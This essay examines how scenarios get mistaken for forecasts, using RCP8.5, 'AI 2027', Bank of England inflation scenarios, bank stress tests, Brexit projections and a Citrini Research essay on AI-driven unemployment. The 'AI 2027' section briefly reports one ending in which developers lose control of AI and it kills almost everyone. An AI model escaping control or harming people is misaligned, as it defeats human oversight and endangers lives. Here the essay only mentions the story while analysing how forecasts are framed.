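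On 16 May, Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *The Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC had neither developed the scenario nor withdrawn it, and that calling RCP8.5 wrong misrepresents its purpose because emissions scenarios are not predictions.

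They are right about that, though this defence is more limited than it seems. The simulation of the port's closure has not failed if the port never closes, and emissions lower than those in RCP8.5 don't refute a claim about how RCP8.5 emissions would affect the climate.

The conditional claim itself can be false. Researchers can run a climate model with past emissions and compare the warming it simulates with the warming observed. If the model simulates too much warming, its results for RCP8.5 are suspect too, whether or not emissions follow that scenario.

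Whether a scenario is plausible is also a matter of judgment, which van Vuuren and colleagues admit is subjective and changes over time. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so anyone who publishes a scenario as plausible has made a weak forecast. Calling RCP8.5 plausible was defensible in 2011, when global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. But in 2017 Ritchie and a colleague questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, and solar and wind power were getting cheaper much faster than its developers had expected. Using it in 2020 as the likely no-policy future was therefore harder to justify.

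People who used the scenario as a forecast made a forecast themselves, even if the climate modellers did not, and it can be wrong like any other. Schmidt, who has little patience with critics of RCP8.5, concedes that consultants and banks have used climate projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular pathway is the most likely.

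The scientists Chris Field and Marcia McNutt defended the expectation itself in a letter in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*. They called the business-as-usual label "100% accurate", though imprecise, for a world that keeps relying on fossil fuels with no climate policy. They argued that until recently it was reasonable to expect a no-policy future to look like RCP8.5, and that warnings about such a future had helped to prevent it. This is hard to reconcile with van Vuuren's statement to McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". Warnings probably sped up climate policy, and policy helped to make renewables cheap. But if van Vuuren is right, emissions in most no-policy worlds would have fallen short of RCP8.5 anyway, so the warnings can't explain the whole gap between RCP8.5 and actual emissions.

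The defence also assumes that climate scientists distinguish the two kinds of claim. In IPCC usage, a projection describes a possible development and a prediction describes a probable one. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray 2013) reports two surveys in which climate scientists matched the words to these meanings. In the first, which Bray and Hans von Storch published in 2009, about 29% chose "projection" for the most probable outcome and about 20% chose "prediction" for a possible one. In 2013 the figures were 28% and 16%.

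The 2013 survey also asked whether scientists are more inclined to make a prediction or a projection from a scenario simulation. About 35% of respondents with five years' experience or less said a prediction, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen years. So did 12% of respondents who had worked with the IPCC and 23% of those who had not. Bray reports no group sizes, so chance may explain some of these differences. The question was about scientists in general, so some respondents may have been describing colleagues whose habits they disliked.

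In a comment under Bray's post, the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr., father of the RCP8.5 critic, argued that a projection is just a "what if" prediction and that using a separate word for it adds confusion. Von Storch replied that the difference between possible and probable justifies a separate word. The distinction is worth making, but at least a fifth of specialists did not give the two words the meanings the IPCC does. Someone who publishes an AI simulation therefore can't expect a general reader to understand "projection" as a warning that the simulation is not a forecast.

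### "AI 2027"

Readers had better grounds for treating "AI 2027" as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027, speed up AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, developers race ahead and lose control of AI, which kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control. The introduction describes this as a scenario and also as the authors' "best guess".

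The year in the title "AI 2027" had been its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for human-level AI to arrive, according to a note they later added to the website. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. One author's median was 2028.

A forecast's mode and median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% for later years or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of that year is only 30%. The cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. A reader who sees "2027" in a title will probably assume that the chance of the event happening by then is much higher than 30%.

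The title stayed the same over the next nineteen months, while the authors' median forecasts moved from a little later than 2027 to much later, and then back to about 2027. By 2026, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", whose authors all put the likely arrival of such AI in 2027. That forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company.

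JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The story's two endings depend on a similar choice. Vance could take the dilemma seriously without believing in the date, and a scenario can be useful in this way even to a reader who thinks it unlikely.

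Critics focused on the forecast. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the calculations accompanying the story. Titotal found that one of the growth curves produced superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Titotal also objected to attaching a weak model to a gripping story and presenting the result as rigorous research. The AI Futures Project had published estimates and defended them, so it could not have answered, as the climate scientists did, that a scenario is not a prediction.

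Reading "AI 2027" as a forecast was therefore partly correct. "AI 2027" did predict that AI would advance roughly this fast, and anyone may hold it to that. It did not predict that every event in its story would happen. As with the port story, each added step made the whole less likely, so even the most likely history anyone could write can be almost certain not to happen as written. The title does not separate the date, which was a serious estimate, from the plot, which was meant to make that estimate vivid.

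### Choosing a name

We can't tell from the history of RCP8.5 how much of the misuse came from its label. It was also the only no-policy pathway researchers could use, and Pielke thinks journals, university press offices and reporters all favoured its striking results. But a name that is easy to change before publication becomes very hard to change afterwards.

The safest name for a scenario describes the condition it assumes. Readers can see from "three-month port closure" what the modeller assumed, while "port crisis" could be a result or a warning. If the scenario depends on a second unusual assumption, that belongs in the name too. For example, "no climate policy" would have been an incomplete name for RCP8.5. Calling it "no climate policy, high coal use" would have made it much harder to mistake for the ordinary course of events.

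An author who does expect the scenario to happen should say so next to the name and specify which part they expect. A year in a title needs particular care. If the year is an assumption, as in a simulation of a closure set in 2028, the author can move it to the description. If it is an estimate, the subtitle can give the probability and the date the estimate was made, as in "30% likely by the end of 2027, as of April 2025". Otherwise readers will supply their own probability, and the author may spend years correcting it.

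Modellers use words such as "baseline", "reference" and "central" for a standard of comparison, but many readers take them to mean the expected case. If a comparison needs a baseline, the baseline's name can state what stays fixed, such as "laws in force in March 2026". Readers can then also tell from the name when the baseline is out of date, which they can't with "business as usual".

Van Vuuren and colleagues have given their new climate scenarios plain names based on emissions, such as High and Very Low. These are clearly better than codes like SSP5-8.5, but they have weaknesses. A reader may take a medium scenario for the most likely one. Here that has some basis, since the medium scenarios are anchored to current policy, and the designers expect people to judge the highest and lowest less likely than those in between. "High" also means something different in each new set, so authors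 should give the set's year along with the name.

| Name | What a reader may conclude | A clearer name |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | This will happen unless somebody acts | No climate policy, high coal use |
| Port crisis 2028 | Somebody expects a crisis in 2028 | Three-month port closure |
| Medium | This is the most likely outcome | Policies of 2025 continue |
| AI 2027 | The whole story will probably happen in 2027 | Rapid AI progress: one path, set in our most likely year (April 2025) |

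Clear names tend to be long, and people will shorten them, so the author should also choose the short form and use it in the charts and file names that others will copy. "Port closure" still describes its scenario when used as a short form, but when "high-emission" was dropped from Riahi's phrase, the remaining words named a different scenario.

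## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

The port city's simulation could not show how likely a closure was, so the modellers, an outside expert or the councillor had to estimate the probability. In 2001 climate scientists argued about whether experts should publish such estimates. In 2026 the Bank of England published a set of scenarios without a central forecast, and three months later it published a set that included one.

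### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the 21st century and gave no probability for any of them. Its 2001 assessment used them to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100. Readers could not tell whether 5.8°C was about as likely as 3°C or very unlikely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought it was a mistake to present scenarios without probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. According to the IPCC (2007), he and others warned that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all of them were equally likely.

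Giving every scenario equal odds favors outcomes that the author has split into more scenarios. Suppose the port city receives three scenarios: no closure, a two-week closure and a three-month closure. A reader who treats them as equally likely gives the long closure a 33% chance. If the author splits the long closure into one caused by a strike and one caused by a storm, the same reader gives it a 50% chance, even though the port is no more likely to close.

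Schneider's side also thought experts would make better estimates than their readers. In another chapter, the IPCC (2007) summarises the argument that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision makers "will inevitably assign probabilities themselves", without the techniques specialists use to control known biases.

Other researchers did attach probabilities to the warming. The IPCC reports that Reilly and colleagues put the 90% range at 1.1C to 4.5C, while Wigley and Raper, using different methods, found 1.7C to 4.9C. The two ranges differ by about half a degree at each end, but both leave out 5.8C, the top of the IPCC's range. Readers given either one would have known that warming that high was unlikely.

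Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied two months after Schneider that researchers should study every potential outcome and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". The case for their view rests on how human choices differ from weather. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check how often it rained on similar days, but there are no similar centuries to compare with this one, and emissions in 2080 depend on inventions and laws that don't exist yet. People can also react to the estimate, so a high probability of disaster might lead to the policy that prevents it. Any probability given for such an outcome would therefore be somebody's opinion, which many readers would mistake for a measurement.

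The 2001 assessment also had a more practical reason for not assigning probabilities. Everyone who wrote it agreed that no method of assigning them to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass the IPCC's review. The IPCC's report on the 40 scenarios had also warned that nobody can quantify the uncertainty from factors that modellers leave out because they don't know about them.

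These are good objections to precise probabilities for the year 2100, but they are weaker for many other scenarios. People routinely put odds on elections and strikes, which are also human choices, and anyone can score those forecasters once enough of their questions are settled. An insurer may already price the risk that a port will close next year. The objection about reactions is also easier to handle, because a forecaster can state her policy assumptions and the date of her estimate. She can roughly allow for unknown factors by giving some probability to "none of these scenarios".

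The later history of RCP8.5 gives both sides some support. Many people took it for the expected future, much as Schneider had feared, but later estimates of its likelihood, from well below 1% to 35%, are too far apart for anyone to publish a single figure with confidence. Yet a rough number can correct a serious misreading even if experts can't agree on a precise one, since even from the 35% estimate readers would have learned that RCP8.5 was not the most likely future.

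### Planning without probabilities

Some opponents of probabilities propose using scenarios to test plans instead. They start from what the IPCC calls "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the values to put in it. In this robust-decision approach, analysts begin with the available plans, test each one in many scenarios, look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them, and work out which conditions would make it fail. The engineer Granger Morgan recommended that climate assessors look for strategies of this kind and use uncertainty analysis to limit the range of possible answers where they can't predict one.

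Suppose the port city has three options, with these costs in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Total cost if the port stays open | Total cost if it closes for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Keep refrigerated trucks on standby | 1 | 31 |
| Build a second cold store inland | 6 | 16 |

If p is the chance of a closure, the expected costs are 50p for doing nothing, 1 + 30p for the trucks and 6 + 10p for the cold store. The trucks are cheapest when p is between 5% and 25%. An expert who thinks the chance is 8% and another who thinks it is 20% can recommend the same plan, so the city doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

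The city still has to judge whether the chance lies between 5% and 25%. Some robust-decision methods don't require even that judgement. One common rule is to choose the plan with the smallest greatest possible regret, where regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan would have cost, given what happened. The greatest possible regret is 34 for doing nothing, 15 for the trucks and 6 for the cold store. A city following this rule would build the cold store without estimating any probability.

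But the cold store has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of closure is above 25%. If the chance is 10%, the store costs 7 on average and the trucks cost 4. By following the rule, the city has acted as though a closure were fairly likely, and nobody had to defend that assumption. The city might still be right to build if a food shortage would do harm that the table leaves out, but then it would do better to add that harm to the table, where people can argue about it.

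The threshold is the most useful part of this approach for a scenario author. "Is the chance of closure above 25%?" is much easier to answer than "What is the chance of closure?", and the answer is just as useful for this decision.

### The Bank of England without a central forecast

The February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection, which the Bank called a "reasonable baseline", and some scenarios around it. The Bank expected inflation to return to about 2%. After a war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, the April edition replaced the central projection with scenarios A, B and C.

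The scenarios differed in their energy prices and in their "second-round effects", in which workers win higher wages and firms raise other prices in response to more expensive energy.

| Scenario | Oil price per barrel | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peaks at $108, ends at $72 | None | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| B | Peaks at $108, ends at $81 | Modest | 3.7% | 2.0% |
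| C | Peaks at $130, ends at $92 | Strong | 6.2% | 2.6% |

All three also assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets implied in the 15 working days to 22 April. This matters most in C, because the Bank would probably not let inflation pass 6% without raising rates further. When its staff simulated a policy response to C, the interest rate reached about 5.25% in early 2027 and inflation peaked at a lower level. The 6.2% therefore depends on the Bank not raising rates further.

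A reader who picked the middle scenario would have expected inflation to peak at 3.7%. One who gave each scenario equal odds would have expected about 4.5%, the average of the three peaks. The Bank had not endorsed either figure.

Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank had "produced forecasts for three separate scenarios". That wording is defensible, since Taylor, the Bank policymaker, also calls the scenarios forecasts, conditioned on unusual judgments. But Reuters reversed one of the conditions. In Scenario A, the Bank assumed that households would cut their spending sharply because they "prioritise saving instead", whereas Reuters wrote that they would prioritise spending. Reuters gave the inflation peak correctly.

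Traders continued to put their own odds on interest rates. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports that after the announcement they expected 2.6 rate rises by the end of the year, down from 3, and put the chance of a June rise at about 60%, down from 70%. A reader who wanted a probability could therefore easily find one elsewhere. Traders set such odds after every meeting, so the figures don't show that the missing forecast changed anyone's behaviour.

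### Taylor's case for a central view

In June, Taylor argued that the central forecast still existed even though the Bank had not published it. He writes a forecast as F = f(D; M), where D is the data fed into the model, such as a path for energy prices, and M is the model's parameters, such as how strongly wages respond to prices. A scenario changes D, M or both. Those changes need a baseline to start from, so an error in the unpublished baseline can carry over into every scenario built on it.

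This is convincing for a central bank, which updates the same models every quarter. It applies less well when a language model writes three separate stories about 2030, because the stories may share no baseline. Still, an author who calls one story "high growth" has some idea of normal growth, and readers will want to know what it is.

Taylor's other main argument resembles Schneider's. If a central bank doesn't give a central view, he said, "the risk is that others will fill the vacuum", naming markets, commentators and other policymakers. Households and firms need to know the most likely path for inflation and interest rates so that they can interpret the news. This was Taylor's opinion, and he cited no test of it. But he had seen the Bank's internal figures, so he could describe A and B as reasonably central and C as a more extreme case, which the April report had not done.

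He also pointed out that the Bank had used the word "scenario" differently the last time it dropped its central projection. The single "illustrative scenario" it published in May 2020, early in the pandemic, represented its policymakers' collective best guess, but none of the three scenarios in April 2026 did. Someone who remembered the earlier report could reasonably have looked for a best guess in the later one.

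Taylor also complains about how the April set was built. The energy shock and the second-round effects both get worse from A to B to C. Peak inflation is 2.5 percentage points higher in C than in B, and a reader can't tell how much of that comes from energy and how much from wages. His remedy was a grid of nine scenarios, combining three energy paths with three strengths of second-round effects. The size of the energy shock explained most of the differences between scenarios in the first year, while wage and price responses mattered more in the second and third. The chart of all nine is hard to read, as he more or less admits.

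### The central projection returns

The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again had a central projection, which most of the Bank's policymakers considered a reasonable baseline. It assumed that energy prices would follow the futures markets and that second-round effects would be moderate, and it showed inflation peaking at about 3.2% at the end of 2026. In a "milder" scenario, with slightly cheaper energy and no second-round effects, inflation peaked at 3%. In an "adverse" scenario, oil cost about 30% more than in the central projection and gas about 60% more, second-round effects were much stronger, and inflation peaked at 4.5%.

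These names are much clearer than A, B and C, and a reader who took the middle path for the Bank's baseline would now be right. In *BoE Holds, Shows Limited Inflation Worries*, Herrera (2026) told Scotiabank's clients that the Bank had "returned to presenting a central scenario". Continuum Economics' *BOE* described the central projection as including one quarter-point rate rise and the adverse scenario as requiring a full point. But a central label doesn't stop readers from overlooking other conditions, such as the Bank's caution against treating its simulated interest rates as a guide to its decisions.

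A central projection can also differ from the average outcome. For the third quarter of 2027, inflation was 2.4% in the milder scenario, 2.6% in the central projection and 4.1% in the adverse scenario. If we gave them chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, average inflation would be 2.9%, which is above the central projection because the adverse scenario is much further from it than the milder one. The Bank said that high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation. But its fan chart, which shades the range of likely outcomes around the central projection, did not show this because the Bank based the chart's width only on past forecast errors.

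Energy prices then rose much further. In its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank of England expected inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027, higher than the peak in July's adverse scenario. It had so far seen only limited evidence of the second-round effects assumed in that scenario.

The July projection may still have been reasonable, since it depended on futures prices that soon went out of date. The Bank had also said in July that inflation could exceed the adverse path, though it thought this less likely. But anyone who had treated the milder and adverse scenarios as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong within four months. A reader in April who had averaged the three peaks would have been closer to the November figure than one who had chosen B. This one episode isn't enough evidence that averaging is a good method, but it shows that a central view can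 miss by a lot.

### Scenario synthesis

The Bank chose its July scenarios partly with scenario synthesis, a three-step statistical method that at first looks like a way to calculate the scenarios' probabilities. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the April scenarios.

The analysts first choose a reference distribution, which is a set of probabilities for one variable that represents the overall risk. For inflation a year ahead, they used a survey that asks British firms how likely they think various rates are. Next they express each scenario as a distribution, because even if the assumptions of A hold, inflation could turn out somewhat higher or lower than A's central path. They then look for the mixture of scenarios that best matches the reference:

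mixture = (weight of A × distribution A) + (weight of B × distribution B) + (weight of C × distribution C)

No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to 1. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Inflation in a year | A | B | C | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 70% | 50% | 11% | 37% |
| 3% to 5% | 30% | 45% | 39% | 43% |
| Above 5% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 20% |

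Weighting scenario B by two thirds and scenario C by one third reproduces the reference column exactly. For inflation below 3%, two thirds of 50% plus one third of 11% is 37%. Scenario A describes low inflation too, but it gets no weight because B and C already account for the reference's full 37% chance of that outcome. A's zero weight is not evidence about whether the energy shock will be short or whether wages will respond to it.

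The real results were similar. Brignone and colleagues found that the mixture that best matched the firms' expectations gave B nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. When they mixed all three scenarios, 99 out of 100 inflation rates drawn at random from the middle of the firms' distribution looked consistent with the mixture. Without C, only 87 to 89 did.

They then repeated the exercise for interest rates, and the weights changed. They represented each scenario by the interest rates that a model recommended for it, and derived the reference from the prices of financial options. A and B together received three fifths of the weight, and C received two fifths. The mixture of A and B alone covered only 41% of the upper part of the reference, and adding C raised this to 94%.

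The difference arose partly because firms were giving their views on inflation, while options traders were pricing interest rates. The model also recommended similar rates for A and B, so the method had little basis for telling them apart. Finally, option prices include a premium for risk. Investors may pay extra for protection against high rates, which would make high rates look more likely in the prices than investors believe they are and could have increased the weight of C.

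These weights can't be the probabilities of the scenarios. Scenario C is a single story about energy, wages, inflation and interest rates, so it can't have a one-third chance of happening for inflation and a two-fifths chance for interest rates. A synthesis weight measures how much a scenario contributes to matching a particular reference distribution. Brignone and colleagues say the weights depend on the reference, and that policymakers may reasonably choose others. The Bank's staff are now extending the method to inflation, growth and interest rates together, which should at least produce one set of weights.

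The Bank's other figure for C, the 95th percentile, covers only energy prices. Options prices implied roughly a 5% chance of energy prices at least as high as C's. C also requires strong second-round effects, so judging by options prices, the chance of everything in C happening, or something worse, is at most about 5%. C can still get a third of the weight in the synthesis because it is the only scenario with much high inflation, so it has to represent every reason firms had for expecting high inflation, including reasons unrelated to oil. A journalist looking for "the chance of Scenario C" could find 5%, 33% and 40% in the Bank's own material, but none of these figures is the probability of that scenario.

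Synthesis is useful for finding gaps in a set of AI scenarios. The person who built the set could compare it with a survey of experts, and a result like the 41% would show that it needs another scenario. But this check depends on what the experts have considered. If they have all overlooked the cold store at the port, a set of scenarios that also leaves it out will score well.

### What to publish

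A probability should refer to an event that somebody can later check. If "Scenario B" is an exact path for inflation, it has almost no chance of happening, so a number beside it has no clear meaning. "Inflation above 5% at some point in 2027" can have a probability, and so can "the port closes to cargo for at least 90 days next year". An author should publish a probability for such an event if the estimate has a basis, such as a record of similar cases, a market price or forecasters with good scores on similar questions. The author should also state who made the estimate and when, and include a probability for "none of these" in the set of scenarios. A language model will produce a probability for any scenario on request, so before publishing one, a builder should compare the model's past estimates with what happened.

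If well-informed people disagree, a range is better than an average because it shows the disagreement. The range is most useful when reported with the probabilities at which the decision would change. "Estimates of a closure run from 8% to 20%, and the standby trucks are the cheapest plan anywhere between 5% and 25%" is enough for the port city to choose among its three plans.

An author can reasonably leave out probabilities when the reader controls the condition. A minister comparing two possible laws has no use for an estimate of which one she will pass. An author can also leave them out when the scenario is deliberately severe and serves to test a plan, or when nobody is willing to defend even a range. In those cases the author should explain the omission and still share any rough ranking. The Bank's April report mentioned that scenario C's energy prices were in the upper tail of what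 options markets implied, but only in the detailed description of the assumptions. The overview could have said, without giving a precise number, that C was much less likely than A or B. This would have helped both the readers who chose the middle scenario and those who gave all three equal odds.

The right number of scenarios depends on whether one of them is central. If one is, three works well, provided the central one is in the middle and is named as central. If none is, an even number leaves no middle scenario for readers to mistake for the central one, a risk Goodhart warned about from experience rather than from an experiment. Four is often a good choice, because two uncertainties with two values each make four combinations, and readers can see what each uncertainty contributes. For the port, these could be a short or long closure, with or without spare cold storage. Some readers will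 still give each of the four a 25% chance unless the author tells them otherwise. Larger grids, such as Taylor's nine, are better kept for an appendix.

A single scenario is the riskiest choice, because readers have nothing to compare it with and will probably take it for the author's best guess. The author should say whether it is.

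## The words "not a forecast" in bank stress tests and markets

Authors who publish a scenario without a probability often add that it is not a forecast. Bank regulators say this in their stress tests, and in February 2026 a research newsletter said it at the top of an essay that many people blamed for a fall in share prices. Some readers mistook a scenario for a prediction. Others understood the scenario and objected to it, which can look like the same mistake.

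### How a stress test works

A stress test begins with a description of a hypothetical economy. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve set quarterly values for 28 variables, such as unemployment and interest rates, from the start of 2026 to early 2029. It did this twice, for a baseline and for a "severely adverse" scenario in which investors suddenly avoid risk and a global recession follows.

| | Baseline | Severely adverse |
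|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment | 4.6% | 10%, in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | Rise 4% to 5% a year | Fall about 58% in three quarters |
| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Rise 4% to 5% a year | Fall 39% |

The Federal Reserve then estimates what each of 32 large banks would earn and lose in the scenario, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets, so its capital ratio is 12%. In the severely adverse scenario, it loses $9 billion on loans and trading but earns $5 billion from the rest of its business. Its capital falls to $8 billion and its ratio to 8%.

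The bank survives, but under US rules the 4-point fall becomes a buffer that it must hold on top of a 4.5% minimum, so it needs a ratio of at least 8.5% to avoid limits on its dividends. (The full calculation also counts planned dividends and adds a surcharge for the biggest banks.) If a harsher scenario had produced a 6-point fall, the bank would need 10.5%. Banks therefore have a financial interest in how severe the scenario is, whether or not they expect a recession.

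The document's disclaimer, "These scenarios are not Federal Reserve forecasts," is true of both scenarios but means something different for each. The severely adverse scenario is a recession invented to test banks. The baseline follows the average projections in a survey of private forecasters, so it is close to a forecast, just not the Federal Reserve's own. A reader would be right to treat the baseline as the professional consensus, but would learn this only from the sentence before the disclaimer.

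### Complaints that a scenario is too mild or too harsh

In May 2009, during the financial crisis, U.S. regulators published results from the country's first big public stress test, which covered the 19 largest banks under a baseline and a "more adverse" scenario. Critics thought the more adverse scenario was too mild because it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% for the year, and the monthly rate had already reached that level.

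| Average unemployment | Baseline | More adverse | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 9.6% |

The critics were right about 2009, when unemployment was higher than in the adverse scenario, but in 2010 it was lower. Either way, they had not necessarily mistaken the scenario for a forecast. They could have known that the regulators were predicting nothing and still objected that a test of whether banks can survive a terrible recession is not much use if the recession already under way is worse.

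The regulators used the past errors of private forecasters to estimate a chance of about 10% that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the adverse scenario. Surveys of forecasters suggested about 15%. These estimates were forecasts, and they gave readers a much better idea of the scenario's severity than the label "more adverse" did.

Banks usually complain that the scenarios are too harsh. Campbell (2018), in *Bank Stress Test Severity*, compared the Federal Reserve's scenarios from 2011 to 2018 with past US recessions. A one-point rise in unemployment went with a fall in GDP of about 1.3% in the recessions and about 1.9% in the scenarios. The Bank of England's scenarios were closer to British experience. Campbell worked for a trade group of the eight largest US banks, which would benefit from lower requirements, and had to estimate the effect on bank profits with a simple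 model that explained 31% of their past variation. But the comparison was fair, because the Federal Reserve had said that its scenarios would resemble past recessions.

Another objection, that a scenario is implausible, is harder to classify. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) introduced a rule that house prices in a stress scenario would usually fall by at least 25% relative to incomes. One commenter objected that the rule could produce prices that were "unlikely to be realized". The Federal Reserve replied that a crisis can be plausible even if nothing like it has happened before. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records a similar complaint, that the latest scenario was too severe and was implausible in current markets.

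These commenters may have been judging the scenario as a forecast, since being unlikely is a flaw in a forecast but not in a severe scenario. They may also have meant that such a crisis is too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing for it. That argument is reasonable, but it needs an estimate of how likely the crisis is.

One way to tell a misreading from a fair criticism is to ask whether the complaint would still make sense if everyone agreed that the scenario would never happen. A critic could still say that the scenario was too mild to test the banks. But it would make no sense to complain that unemployment didn't reach the scenario's 10%, because that complaint treats the scenario as a forecast.

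### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

In July 2010, European regulators published stress test results for 91 banks, of which seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland accepted an international rescue of €85 billion, partly to support its banks. In March 2011, the Irish central bank found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion of capital.

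A second European test followed in July 2011. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily, with a capital ratio of about 10% in the adverse scenario against a required 5%. Dexia collapsed in October. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion and agreed with France and Luxembourg to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

A pass in these tests meant that a bank's capital would stay above a certain level in one particular downturn. Many people took it to mean that the bank was safe. This mistake is almost the reverse of taking a scenario for a forecast, because people could make it without expecting the downturn to happen. They overlooked the other dangers the bank could face, so a disclaimer saying "this is not a forecast" would not have helped them.

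The two cases also went wrong in different ways. The European tests measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it depended on short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing, so its result could have been accurate and still have given little warning. The Irish banks lost much more on their enormous property loans than the 2010 test had suggested, which was a failure of the test itself that careful reading would not have fixed.

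The regulators share the blame with readers. They published the results partly to restore confidence in the banks, so readers who gained confidence from them responded as intended. Anyone who reports that a plan "passed" a simulation could prevent some of this misreading by stating in the same sentence what it passed, such as "capital stays above 5% in this recession, assuming that the bank can still borrow".

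### The Bank of England's Brexit scenarios

On 28 November 2018, two weeks before Parliament was due to vote on the terms for leaving the European Union, the Bank of England published several Brexit scenarios. In the worst, "disorderly" one, GDP fell by 8%, unemployment rose to 7.5% and house prices dropped by 30%. The Bank said the scenarios were not forecasts and showed what could happen, not necessarily what was most likely.

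The *Guardian*'s headline reported the Bank as saying that a no-deal Brexit "would" be worse than the 2008 financial crisis, when the Bank had said "could". The headline kept the condition that Britain left without a deal, but omitted the disorderly scenario's other assumptions: customs checks would cause severe delays at the border, Britain would lose the trade agreements it had through the EU, and investors would lose so much confidence that the pound fell by a quarter and the Bank raised interest rates to 5.5%. It also left out the Bank's milder no-deal scenario, called "disruptive", in which GDP fell by 3%, much less than in 2008.

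Some supporters of Brexit accused the Bank of trying to frighten the public. This was partly a misreading, because the Bank needed an extreme case to check whether British banks could survive it, and concluded that they could. But a critic could fairly question the scenario's conditions and what would follow from them, by asking whether so many bad things would happen together or whether the Bank would raise interest rates that far in a deep recession.

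In September 2019 the Bank cut the fall in GDP in its worst-case scenario from 8% to 5.5%, mainly because the government, businesses and the financial system had prepared. Some of the scenario's conditions had changed, but the revision would have looked like an admission of error to someone who had read the 8% as a prediction. Britain left the EU in January 2020 with an agreement, so neither figure was directly tested.

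### An essay dated June 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on Sunday, 22 February 2026. Its preface includes the sentence "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The rest is mostly a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

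The memo explains how this happened. Companies replaced office workers with AI, and those workers spent less. The companies that sold to them lost revenue and bought more AI to cut costs, which put more people out of work. Software firms defaulted on their loans, which hurt the life insurers that had invested in them. By summer 2028, investors worry that even homeowners with excellent credit will stop paying their mortgages.

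Almost everything about the memo's form weakens the disclaimer. It is written in the past tense, with invented, dated headlines credited to real news organisations such as Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*, and it describes troubles at real companies, including DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express. The memo returns to the present only near the end, with "But you're not reading this in June 2028."

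They then say they are certain that parts of the scenario won't happen, and "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate". So the disclaimer applies to the crisis but not to the progress in AI that sets it off. A reader who agrees about the progress and finds the chain of consequences convincing is close to treating the scenario as a forecast.

On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. IBM fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000. James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, was surprised. According to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, he told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had known shares would react. Van Geelen thought the essay had set off worries that investors already had.

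Van Geelen's investments suggest that he meant the disclaimer. Fahrutdinov reports that Citrini's portfolio held AI-related shares such as Nvidia and was not designed for a financial crisis, and that the firm had not bet against DoorDash or American Express. Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, a summary of an interview, puts the chance of the scenario at 10% to 15%. If van Geelen believed that, including the number in the preface would have been very useful, because it would have shown that he expected something else but thought the scenario likely enough for investors to care about.

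### How journalists and critics read it

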